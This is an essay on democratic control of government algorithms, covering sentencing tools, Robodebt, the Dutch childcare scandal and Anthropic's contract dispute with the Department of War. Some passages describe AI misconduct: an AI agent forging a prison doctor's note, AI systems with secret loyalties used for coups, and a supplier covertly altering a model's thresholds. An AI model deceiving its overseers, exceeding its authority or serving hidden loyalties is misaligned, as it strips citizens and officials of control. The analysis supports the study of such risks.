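Taylor calls this principle "meaningful public control", which is easily confused with citizens' control over the state. The principle concerns who controls criminal sentences, but it depends on citizens' control, because that control is part of what makes someone a public agent. In theory, every citizen could line up in the courtroom after a trial to express disapproval. Since nobody has time for that, they delegate the task. Some philosophers say that a delegate acts in the citizens' name if she remains open to political guidance and intervention, and others say that she must stay within her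 mandate. On either view, the community must have some effective control over her. A ministry official who had escaped all such control would seem to lose her standing as a public agent, even if the ministry still employed her.

A private developer can be a public agent, even though the government doesn't employ it, if democratic bodies effectively control its work. Taylor thinks this control requires strict specifications, and asks why a government that can write them would not build the program itself. One answer is that specifying and building take different skills. For example, a council can state what load a bridge must carry without being able to design the bridge. But the hard part of a sentencing program is deciding how much remorse or planning should count, and the developer will decide whatever the specification leaves open.

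Taylor also considers a looser arrangement, based on David Miller's idea that members of a like-minded group share responsibility for what some of them do. If a company's program gives the harshest sentences for crimes that most people find despicable, perhaps its sentences are the people's decisions even though they specified nothing. Taylor doubts this, because Miller's kind of responsibility may explain why taxpayers should compensate someone who got an unjust sentence, but it doesn't make the sentence their decision. Taylor also objects that a company's financial interests may make its values differ from the public's, so the government would need a precise contract after all, or would have to do the work itself.

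Public employees can fail the test as well. If they train a machine-learning model on old cases, none of them has written the rules it uses to recommend a sentence, and it is doubtful whether its recommendations are attributable to them. Taylor suggests that they may need methods for explaining the model, but as noted earlier, such explanations can be untrue.

### Does the argument reach beyond sentencing?

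Jesper Ryberg, another philosopher, doubts that the argument works even for sentencing. The conviction and the punishment already condemn the offender, so anyone who wants the sentencing process to condemn as well must show what this adds. Ryberg also believes that Joe can condemn perfectly well. In some countries the law fixes the fine for minor shoplifting. A judge who tells a thief that stealing is wrong and imposes the set fine of $100 has surely condemned him, even without reasoning about the amount. Ryberg compares Joe to a president who apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated and has an algorithm calculate the compensation. It is hard to believe that the algorithm would spoil the apology, even if a private firm had developed it.

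The fixed fine is a good objection to the claim that Joe must work out the sentence himself. It is a much weaker objection to the third principle, because a legislature chose the amount, and legislators are public agents. The apology is a closer parallel, but there the president's words convey the message and the money makes up for a loss. In sentencing, the number of years is a large part of the message.

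Most government algorithms, however, are not used to condemn anyone. An office that refuses child benefit because the parents earn €200 a year too much is not criticising them, and a police force that uses a forecast of burglaries to plan its patrols is not criticising anyone. Taylor's argument may extend to a penalty for benefit fraud, because such a penalty does express disapproval. It fits a secret watch list badly. The label "terrorist" strongly condemns a person, but nobody outside the agency sees the agency apply it, so it cannot serve as public condemnation.

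Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, give a reason that covers these cases too. They imagine a public authority that makes important decisions about people using software it does not understand. The chief executive of the company that supplies the software is a more sensitive social thinker than anyone in the government, and has the software follow sounder principles than the authority asked for. Everyone ends up better off. Loi and Spielkamp compare this to an undemocratic government that happens to promote its people's welfare better than a democratic one would. The people do not govern themselves in either case. Loi and Spielkamp describe giving a developer that much influence over public decisions as a benign form of technocracy.

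Suppose a benefit office wants to stop payments whenever the probability of fraud is above 50%, but the supplier quietly sets the threshold at 80% to protect honest families. Fewer of them lose their rent money, but parliament and the minister believe a different policy is in force. If voters demanded a stricter or gentler policy, the minister would not know what to change.

Someone who cares only about results will ask why the families should suffer for the sake of a principle. One reply is that the next chief executive may be worse, and office staff who never noticed the first change won't notice the second. That reply depends on the facts, since a company might stay benevolent for decades. Loi and Spielkamp's argument doesn't depend on the facts, but it will persuade only people who value self-government for its own sake, and they acknowledge that such principles may not persuade everyone.

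The argument also needs an account of how much influence is too much. Unelected civil servants shape policy, and the director of the benefit office might have chosen 80% herself. She differs from the supplier's engineers because the minister can ask for her reasons and overrule her. If the minister could do the same with the supplier, its engineers would come close to meeting Taylor's definition of public agents.

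### What should a purchase contract secure?

A contract can give the authority much of this power, if the authority asks for it before signing. To keep the decisions that matter, a benefit office that buys a fraud model could insist on the right to:

- choose the thresholds itself, with no default that takes effect if it does nothing;
- learn where the training data came from, and which groups they barely cover;
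- test the model on its own files, and publish the results;
- approve each new version before caseworkers use it;
- take its data and records to another supplier when the contract ends.

The last item matters because an office that can't leave has little power to enforce the other four. The 16 sets of public-sector guidelines that Loi and Spielkamp studied include a recommendation that the public sector should own, understand and effectively control key infrastructure, such as the data and the algorithms that learn from them. A small council will find that difficult, because it may have one person who understands machine learning and a choice of three products, each with standard terms. Councils could demand more if they bought together.

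Suppliers often invoke trade secrecy against such demands. In the *Loomis* case, the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighs its factors, so the judges who were supposed to correct for its faults could not examine its method to find them. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its method from competitors, but that does not justify withholding it from the customer, because the company can usually show it to the authority and an independent tester in confidence.

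Secrecy also divides responsibility between the authority that uses the software and the developer that made it. Loi and Spielkamp point out that if citizens can question the authority but not the developer, and the software serves the developer's goals, they get answers in form but not in substance. The official truthfully explains what she knows about her decision, but she doesn't know how the developer's goals shaped it.

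### When the supplier limits the state

A supplier may also openly refuse to let the state use its product for certain purposes. In 2024 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later ruling, reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

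Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and that Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were beyond what present technology could do safely and reliably. Fortune (2026) reported the company's complaint that the Department's new contract language "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

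The Department saw this as a question of authority. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called it a simple, common-sense request to use the model "for all lawful purposes" and said that a refusal could jeopardise military operations. The Department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Anthropic later answered that operational decisions were the military's business, and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

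On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company over dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August a federal judge in California held that one designation was "unlawful retaliation".

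In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. For the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the Department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider…*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The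 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Does a company's refusal protect citizens?

The Department can appeal to the same principle that Loi and Spielkamp defend, because Americans elect the president and Congress but not Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that a supplier which "reserves control over lawful military uses" creates uncertainty in operations. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to others. For example, the firm behind a tax office's fraud model might forbid its use on large companies. Few people would call that clause a safeguard, since it would change who pays tax if the office had no other model.

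However, refusing to help the state do something is different from deciding what the state does. The chief executive in Loi and Spielkamp's example changes what the state does without its knowledge. Anthropic stated its limits in a contract, and the Department remained free to buy elsewhere. By September the Department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). An open refusal takes control from citizens only to the extent that the state cannot replace the supplier.

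For the same reason, it offers citizens little protection. If the other suppliers accept "any lawful use", the Department can do with their models whatever Anthropic's terms prohibited. A company could also remove the limit from its contract under new managers or to win a large enough order, and citizens would have no vote on that either.

Judge Katsas feared hidden changes to the model, which would be a real loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that his colleague Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. An authority that can't examine a model can't check whether its supplier is keeping to the contract, even if that supplier has agreed to every lawful use. Replacing the supplier therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the new contract gives the Department better means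 of testing what it buys.

"Any lawful use" does not by itself put citizens in control either. It leaves the limits to the law, as a democracy should want, provided that the law addresses the use in question. Where Congress has not clearly addressed AI that searches personal information about millions of people, the Department's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, and they may do so in secret. Congress had left a gap, which the company was filling with its contract terms and the Department with its reading of the law.

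The refusal did help citizens in one respect, because they learned of a choice that the Department and its supplier might otherwise have made privately. Companies can inform the public this way only if they can object openly without the state punishing them. According to Huamani, the California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Voters still need their representatives to act on the information. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would bind the Department whichever model it used, and a later Congress could change them.

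## What can go wrong when the state does control its algorithms?

Suppose a benefit office understands its fraud model, chooses the thresholds itself, plants errors to test its caseworkers and has a contract that lets it inspect every new version. It could still use the model to take money from people who owe nothing. Better control would only make it more efficient at this, unless somebody outside the office could stop it.

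### Four combinations

The two halves of Robbins's double requirement can hold or fail separately, which gives four combinations.

| | The public controls the state | The public does not control the state |
|---|---|---|
| The state controls its algorithm | The office checks the claims that parliament wants it to check, and stops if parliament changes its mind | The office efficiently carries out a policy that voters never approved or cannot stop |
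| The state does not control its algorithm | The model harms people in ways nobody chose, but parliament finds out and has the office switch it off | The model harms people in ways nobody chose, and nobody outside the office can end it |

Control comes in degrees, so real cases fall between these descriptions, but the table still helps to show what a remedy can do. Explanations, envelopes, tests of reviewers and better contracts all help a state that has lost control of an algorithm, but they do little for citizens whose government knows what its algorithm does and intends to keep using it.

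### How Robodebt created debts

Australia had a government of that kind, or close to it, between 2015 and 2019. A scheme known as Robodebt sought to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the earnings that recipients had reported with the income in their tax records. According to Services Australia, which now does this work, the department calculated debts by averaging when the two differed and nobody had explained why. It spread the income in the tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year, but a person's benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight.

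For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the other 13. She would have earned A$13,000, an average of A$500 over the 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
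|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her averaged earnings | none, as she made no claim | A$350 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayments add up to A$2,600. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

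The average would have been exact if she had earned A$500 every fortnight. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits don't have them. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that it suits students especially badly because the academic and tax years don't line up.

A mismatch between two sets of records is a fair reason to ask someone for payslips, but under Robodebt, officials treated it as proof of a debt unless the person could explain it, sometimes for a job they had left years before. The averaging involved no machine learning. It was simple division by 26, which was easy to understand, and it worked exactly as designed.

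### Who knew that averaging was unlawful?

In August 2022 a new government appointed Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, to find out how this had happened. In her report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), she concluded that the department's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

According to the legal journal LSJ, Human Services set out the idea in an internal minute in June 2014 that did not mention any legal obstacle. In October it described the plan to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Social Services took its own legal advice and learned before the end of the year that the proposed averaging did not comply with the law. SBS reported that one official told the inquiry this advice should have ended the proposal immediately. But Social Services never passed the advice on to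 Human Services. Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never asked them outright whether averaging was lawful.

Meanwhile, in February 2015, officials sent a minute about the proposal to Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, the ministers for the two departments, and Cabinet then approved the scheme as a budget measure. It was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, according to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officials had warned in the minute that the law would have to change, but the version that reached Cabinet said that it would not. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the warning had disappeared. In a passage quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, it also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials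 had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, yet it ran for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, investigated it in 2017. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, but decisions against averaging did not stop the scheme (Schneider, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that it had rejected averaging. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer. A former chief lawyer at Social Services told the inquiry about three pieces of advice, the earliest from 2014, that the scheme was unlawful. He had not raised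 them with the department because he believed they were "no longer of significance" (JURIST, *Australia royal commission*, 2023). Stuart Robert, a later minister, publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with figures that, in the Commission's words, "he knew could not be right".

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) condenses the preface, in which Holmes wrote of dishonesty and collusion to keep Robodebt's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. Holmes was also struck by how far public servants would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings. Ministers had talked for years as though welfare fraud were common, but the evidence before the inquiry was that it was minuscule.

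### Repayment and blame

The scheme ended only after lawsuits. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled it unlawful, and that November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June (APRA 2024). The next government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

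The New Daily (2023) values the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, money the state had no right to. The fund for everything else held A$112 million, and BTW Media notes that it also had to cover legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a further claim, which relied on what the Royal Commission had uncovered. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

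Holmes used a sealed chapter, now public, to refer several people for investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported on six of them in March 2026, nearly 12 years after the first minute. It examined how the proposal reached Cabinet, how the department dealt with the Ombudsman's investigation, and what happened after the head of Human Services raised concerns in 2018.

### Did the state control Robodebt?

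One could object that Robodebt is a case of lost control after all. Averaging failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to what people had earned while on benefits. On that view, the scheme was an engineering failure that a good technical standard would have caught.

It would have been an odd kind of loss of control, however, because the officials in charge could read the formula, change it or stop using it whenever they liked. The people who had seen the legal advice and let the scheme go on were in much the same position as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's commander with the unlawful weapon, but Cabinet was not in that position if it had been misled. Some parts of the state knew what the scheme was and kept that from other parts, including those that voters could most easily remove.

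The remedy therefore has little to do with the algorithm. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that every new proposal to Cabinet state whether the law has to change and include any legal advice on that point. It also recommended that the government open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts. Publishing the formula in 2015 might have brought the criticism forward by a year. But critics had worked out what was wrong by the end of 2016, and the scheme was still running when Australians re-elected the government in May 2019.

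Requiring a caseworker to sign each debt would have achieved even less, because she would have signed after comparing the average with the reported income and finding that they differed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to place in the table, because both the tax office's control over its model and parliament's control over the tax office were poor.

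The Dutch tax office paid working parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2012 it regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form wrongly or paid too little of their own share, according to NL Times (2020). These parents lost the allowance without an explanation and had to return what they had received. Officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious. The state accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

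A self-learning risk model scored applications and helped to decide which applicants the officials checked. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection regulator later found discriminatory. An official who received a file with a high score did not learn what had raised it. If the check turned up a mistake, an all-or-nothing rule determined how much the parent lost. Suppose a mother received €9,000 and should have paid €1,000 herself, but could prove only €900 of that. The tax office took back all €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have taken back a tenth of the allowance, or €900.

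A parent's average loss is the chance of a check, times the chance that the check finds a mistake, times the amount the office reclaims. The model affected the chance of a check, and the rule fixed the amount reclaimed. If checks find a mistake in 30% of files, and the model doubles a foreign mother's chance of a check from 5% to 10%, her chance of having to repay money rises from 1.5% to 3%, and her average loss doubles.

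| Average loss per parent | All-or-nothing rule | Proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model doubles her chance of a check | €270 | €27 |
| The model treats her like everyone else | €135 | €13.50 |

With these invented figures, repairing the model would halve the loss, while softening the rule would cut it to a tenth. The €270 loss is an average. Most families lost nothing, and a few lost €9,000 each, which they had usually already spent on childcare. Even under a proportionate rule, the discrimination would have continued until somebody removed nationality from the model.

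The tax office needed better control over its model, and the Netherlands needed better control over the tax office, though it is less clear that parliament wanted that control. The all-or-nothing rule was the tax office's strict reading of a law that parliament had passed, and the country's highest general administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. When the press reported in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were abusing Dutch benefits, MPs demanded tougher action. A parliamentary inquiry later found that MPs and the press had created a hype. To that extent the officials were doing what the public's representatives had asked for, and more public control in 2013 might well have made things worse for the parents, some of whom were foreign nationals and could not vote in national elections.

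But MPs also made decisions without important information. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax office advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice, and parliament saw it only in 2020. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) criticised the poor information that had reached parliament and the courts, which had prolonged the injustice. The inquiry also found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, as Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported. The second inquiry, whose conclusions the House of Representatives published in 2024 as *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and justice"), likewise found that all three branches of government had failed to see how unjustly they were treating people.

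The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and two months later the prime minister's party came first in the general election. In 2024 many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and one couple was still fighting to get back children the authorities had placed in a foster home, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

### Officials who can refuse, delay or leak

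In both countries, people inside the authority saw the problem. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director at Human Services who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. A colleague shared her reservations but felt there was no time. Others told the inquiry they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. These objections failed, but a state that relies on human workers at least has to overcome them. Several writers now worry that a state that no longer needs those workers would not face such objections.

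Rulers have always depended on subordinates who might not obey. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, uses the story to argue that practical limits have restrained American presidents more than constitutional ones. Nearly three million federal employees make decisions every day, while a president has time to form a view on perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Officials can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist it. An AI system trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against the president's preferences. It could even supply a presidential opinion on issues the president may never have thought about, such as organic food labels.

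The president probably would not control that last decision. If the system guesses wrong, its guess will still carry the president's authority, and the people who train and correct the system will have more say over food labels than any elected official.

Enforcement is a plainer case, because automating it can make the law harsher without anyone voting for the change. Rozenshtein points out that legislatures set penalties on the assumption that officials will overlook most minor offences. If the fine for filing a form late is €500 and inspectors catch one late filer in 20, filing late costs €25 on average. If a computer catches every late filer, it costs €500, twenty times as much.

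Officials can also refuse openly or go to the press. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), by O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, lists abuses that came to light because insiders spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An AI system built to protect government secrets would not report abuses unless its designers had designed it to do so. Officials might give their most controversial work to such systems for this reason.

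Records could partly make up for this. Holmes had to reconstruct much of Robodebt from emails and briefs because direct evidence was scarce. A government's AI systems could keep a fuller log than any official does, but whoever runs them could also decide to keep none. DiNapoli (2026), in a reply to Rozenshtein, likewise warns that an AI model centred on the Oval Office could change the record of government as well as its decisions.

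Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar carried the argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police officers and administrators, any of whom may refuse. An AI workforce loyal only to the head of state would remove that obstacle. The paper also covers systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the government but serve whoever tampered with them. In that case the state would have lost control of its algorithms, whereas a workforce openly loyal to the ruler would give the state, or at least its ruler, more control than any government has had before.

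It is unclear how much protection reluctant officials offer in practice. The famous leaks suggest that they offer a lot, but Robodebt suggests otherwise, since the lawyers who knew kept quiet and the department carried on for years. Such examples can't settle the question, because schemes that officials quietly stopped leave little trace, as do abuses that nobody exposed.

### Can designers build refusal into AI?

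AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer as a human employee would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they should refuse to break the law even when their superiors tell them to. It calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". A henchman would obey the law only where breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

The example is set in an American prison, where a prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to save his sight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note that tells the pharmacy to withhold the medicine. The prisoner can't reach his lawyer in time, and his eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, he can sue her for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on her behalf. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, he can't sue it,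 because the law allows such suits only against a "person", which the agent is not. The medical staff are not liable, because the agent deceived them. The state has immunity, and it has no damages to pay on anyone's behalf because nobody owes any, so the prisoner gets nothing.

A legislature could close that gap by making the state liable for what its AI agents do, whatever their design. Liability would compensate the prisoner but would not prevent the loss of his sight, so O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to keep agents out of certain government jobs unless someone has shown that they reliably follow the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into them. Rozenshtein lists O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal among possible remedies, but observes that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following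 the law means.

The two benefit scandals show how far an AI agent designed to refuse unlawful orders would help, if it worked. An agent that compared Robodebt's formula with the Social Security Act would have had good grounds to refuse. But if it had been told to accept the government's reading of the law, it would have read in the Cabinet papers that no change in the law was necessary, and carried on. In the Netherlands, an agent that strictly followed the law would have reclaimed the full €9,000 until October 2019, because the courts said that the tax office could. A human official might have broken the rule out of pity, though few seem to have done so.

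### If the state no longer needs its citizens

A state needs the cooperation of its citizens as well as its officials. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and willing recruits had reason to build schools and extend the vote. They think this dependence may matter more than elections. If AI came to do most of the work and much of the policing, the government would lose less by ignoring voters. People could still protest, but a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers' labour, and the police might predict a demonstration and break it up before it grew.

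No ruler has to plan this. Each ministry could replace staff to cut costs and work faster, or because a rival country had done so. Every system could work as intended, and the state would have excellent control over its algorithms throughout.

The evidence comes mainly from "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens without giving them much say. Norway has a lot of oil and is a strong democracy, but it was already one before it found the oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the state's dependence on taxpayers that helped to create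 them, at least for some decades.

The tax proposed in *Position* may help less than hoped. The paper calls for governments to pass it early, while they still have a reason to care about voters. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state payments depend more on the state, while the state depends less on them. Most governments still rely heavily on their citizens for revenue, so this danger is further off than the replacement of officials.

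### The case for obedient systems

There is also a good democratic argument against official resistance. Nobody elected the officials whose resistance Rozenshtein values. If voters choose a government that promises to pay carers more, and civil servants who dislike the policy delay it for three years, the voters have lost control of the state. Officials also resist for bad reasons. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many local officials in the South obstructed the ruling for years. An obedient system would have admitted Black children to those schools. It would also take no bribes and could apply the same rule in every town.

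Rozenshtein rejects a version of this argument and suggests that professional independence and expert dissent protect people from tyranny. The argument starts from the Supreme Court's emphasis that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. If that makes the president the voice of the people, a system that applied the president's preferences to every federal decision would maximize democratic accountability. Rozenshtein calls this the absurd yet logical conclusion of the theory that the president should control the entire executive branch. In a more conciliatory joint article, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter grant that AI could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters, and that reasonable people disagree about how much officials should slow a president down.

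The argument for obedience is strongest where the public controls the orders. Voters do not choose a president's every preference, and a president's wishes are not law, because Congress makes the law. A system that faithfully carried out published instructions within the limits of a statute would serve voters better than one that guessed what the president wanted. Legislators could read the instructions and courts could test them against the statute, which would make the system easier to inspect than most human departments.

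Mistakes also differ in how easily voters can undo them. If stubborn officials block a good policy, its supporters can campaign on it again and appoint better managers. But voters may not get another chance if a government uses obedient systems to spy on its opponents or ignore an election. That is a reason to keep people who can refuse orders in the police, the army and the offices that run elections, even if this makes them less efficient. The reason is much weaker for the office that calculates child benefit, because refusals there seldom protect democracy and delays can leave families short of rent.

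## What would it mean for citizens to control the state?

In a country with ten million voters, a mother who has lost her child benefit gets one vote every few years, and that vote also has to reflect her views on taxes, hospitals and wars. It will almost certainly never decide an election. If citizens control the state, they do so together, and at any moment many of them dislike what it is doing. A theory of public control has to explain how people can share control of a state that often acts against their wishes.

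### Influence with a direction

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines control as influence that imposes a direction. Suppose that thousands of parents write angry letters about a fraud model, and the minister reacts by keeping the next model secret. The parents had influence but not control, because policy did not move in the direction they wanted. For Pettit, that direction need not be anybody's favourite policy, but it has to be one that people who must live together are ready to accept.

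Citizens must share this control equally, and giving each of them one vote is not enough to ensure that. Imagine that 100 citizens vote on ten bills, and each bill passes by 60 votes to 40. If the losses are spread evenly, each citizen is on the winning side six times. If the same 40 people lose every time, the other 60 win all ten votes, even though every vote counts the same. An essay on Pettit's model, published by the technology think tank IEET, calls people who always lose a "sticky minority" and gives members of a religious or ethnic minority as the classic example.

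Control also must not depend on the rulers' goodwill. Pettit takes this condition from the republican tradition, which runs from the defenders of ancient Rome to the American revolutionaries. A slave with an indulgent master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Parents are in a similar position if a benefit office corrects its model only because the current director is kind. They have control if any director would have to respond, because a court could order it or parliament could cut the office's budget.

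Robbins wants citizens to consent, at least to some degree, to what the state does. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) makes legitimacy depend on every citizen having an equal part in keeping the state under what he calls "a controlling discipline", rather than on each citizen's consent. He does not think a state can justify its power by the benefits it delivers or by the expertise and virtue of the people who run it, since citizens would still have a master, even if a clever and generous one. On this view, an office can't justify a fraud model merely by showing that it is accurate.

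Citizens can impose this discipline by selecting the people in power and by contesting what those people do. They elect legislators, and they can have judges, auditors and statisticians appointed under open procedures. They contest decisions in court, in the press and on the streets, or through organisations that act for them. Most of the time they do not need to act, as long as officials know they are ready to.

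### The tough-luck test

The last condition is that control must be effective. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, proposes a test for whether it is effective enough. People disappointed by a government measure should have reason to think it was "just tough luck" that the measure passed, meaning that they lost under a procedure that took their claims into account along with everyone else's. The government fails the test if they have reason to suspect that somebody hostile or indifferent imposed the measure on them.

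The mother could have lost her benefit in several ways.

| Why the office refused her claim | What she can do about it | Was it just tough luck? |
|---|---|---|
| She earns €200 more than the limit that parliament set after an open debate | Vote and campaign for a higher limit, and appeal if the office has her income wrong | Yes |
| The model misread her irregular wages, although the office had tested it on people with several jobs | Learn the reason, appeal, and get her money within a week | Probably |
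| The model misread her wages, and nobody had tested it on people with several jobs | Appeal without knowing what to dispute | No |
| Parliament knew that the model misread such wages, and kept it because few voters have several jobs | Vote, and lose every time | No |

Pettit designed the test for laws and policies, so applying it to mistakes goes slightly beyond its original purpose. Every large office makes mistakes, and the victim of one can see it as bad luck if the office tried to prevent it and quickly corrected it. In the third row, nobody meant to harm the mother, but she has good reason to resent that nobody checked whether the model worked for people like her. Elected representatives knowingly made the decision in the last row, but it still fails the test because she belongs to a sticky minority.

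The standard is what the mother has reason to think, not how she feels. She may be furious about the income limit and still have no reason to suspect contempt, while another claimant may calmly accept a refusal that ought to outrage her. People will disagree about particular cases. For example, a parent who considers all income limits unjust may never accept that the procedure gave her view due weight.

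*The Limits of Popular Control over Government* raises a deeper objection, that popular control cannot stop a government from dominating its citizens unless one makes controversial assumptions. The mother seems to face a will that is not her own, even if ten million people share control of it. Pettit grants that nobody can control the government alone, but replies that nobody can reasonably expect to, since others have the same claim. This may show only that the power over her is fair, not that she is free of it. But a fair share of control is far more than she has in the last two rows of the table, so the test can identify bad arrangements even if Pettit is wrong about what freedom is.

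### How control differs from accountability

Politicians who promise public control often deliver accountability instead. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor could be a benefit office, and the forum a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body.

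Publishing a model's code or issuing a press release is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what is released and the office does not have to answer questions about it. An ombudsman can be a forum even without the power to punish, since parliament may act on the ombudsman's findings and the publicity alone can damage a career.

Accountability concerns what somebody has already done. Control can also come earlier, through orders, budgets and laws. Bovens calls accountability one form of control, but it can be too weak or too late to change what the state does. The Robodebt inquiry made ministers and officials explain themselves in public, judged them harshly and referred several for investigation. This held them to account, but the government had stopped raising debts from averaged income three years before.

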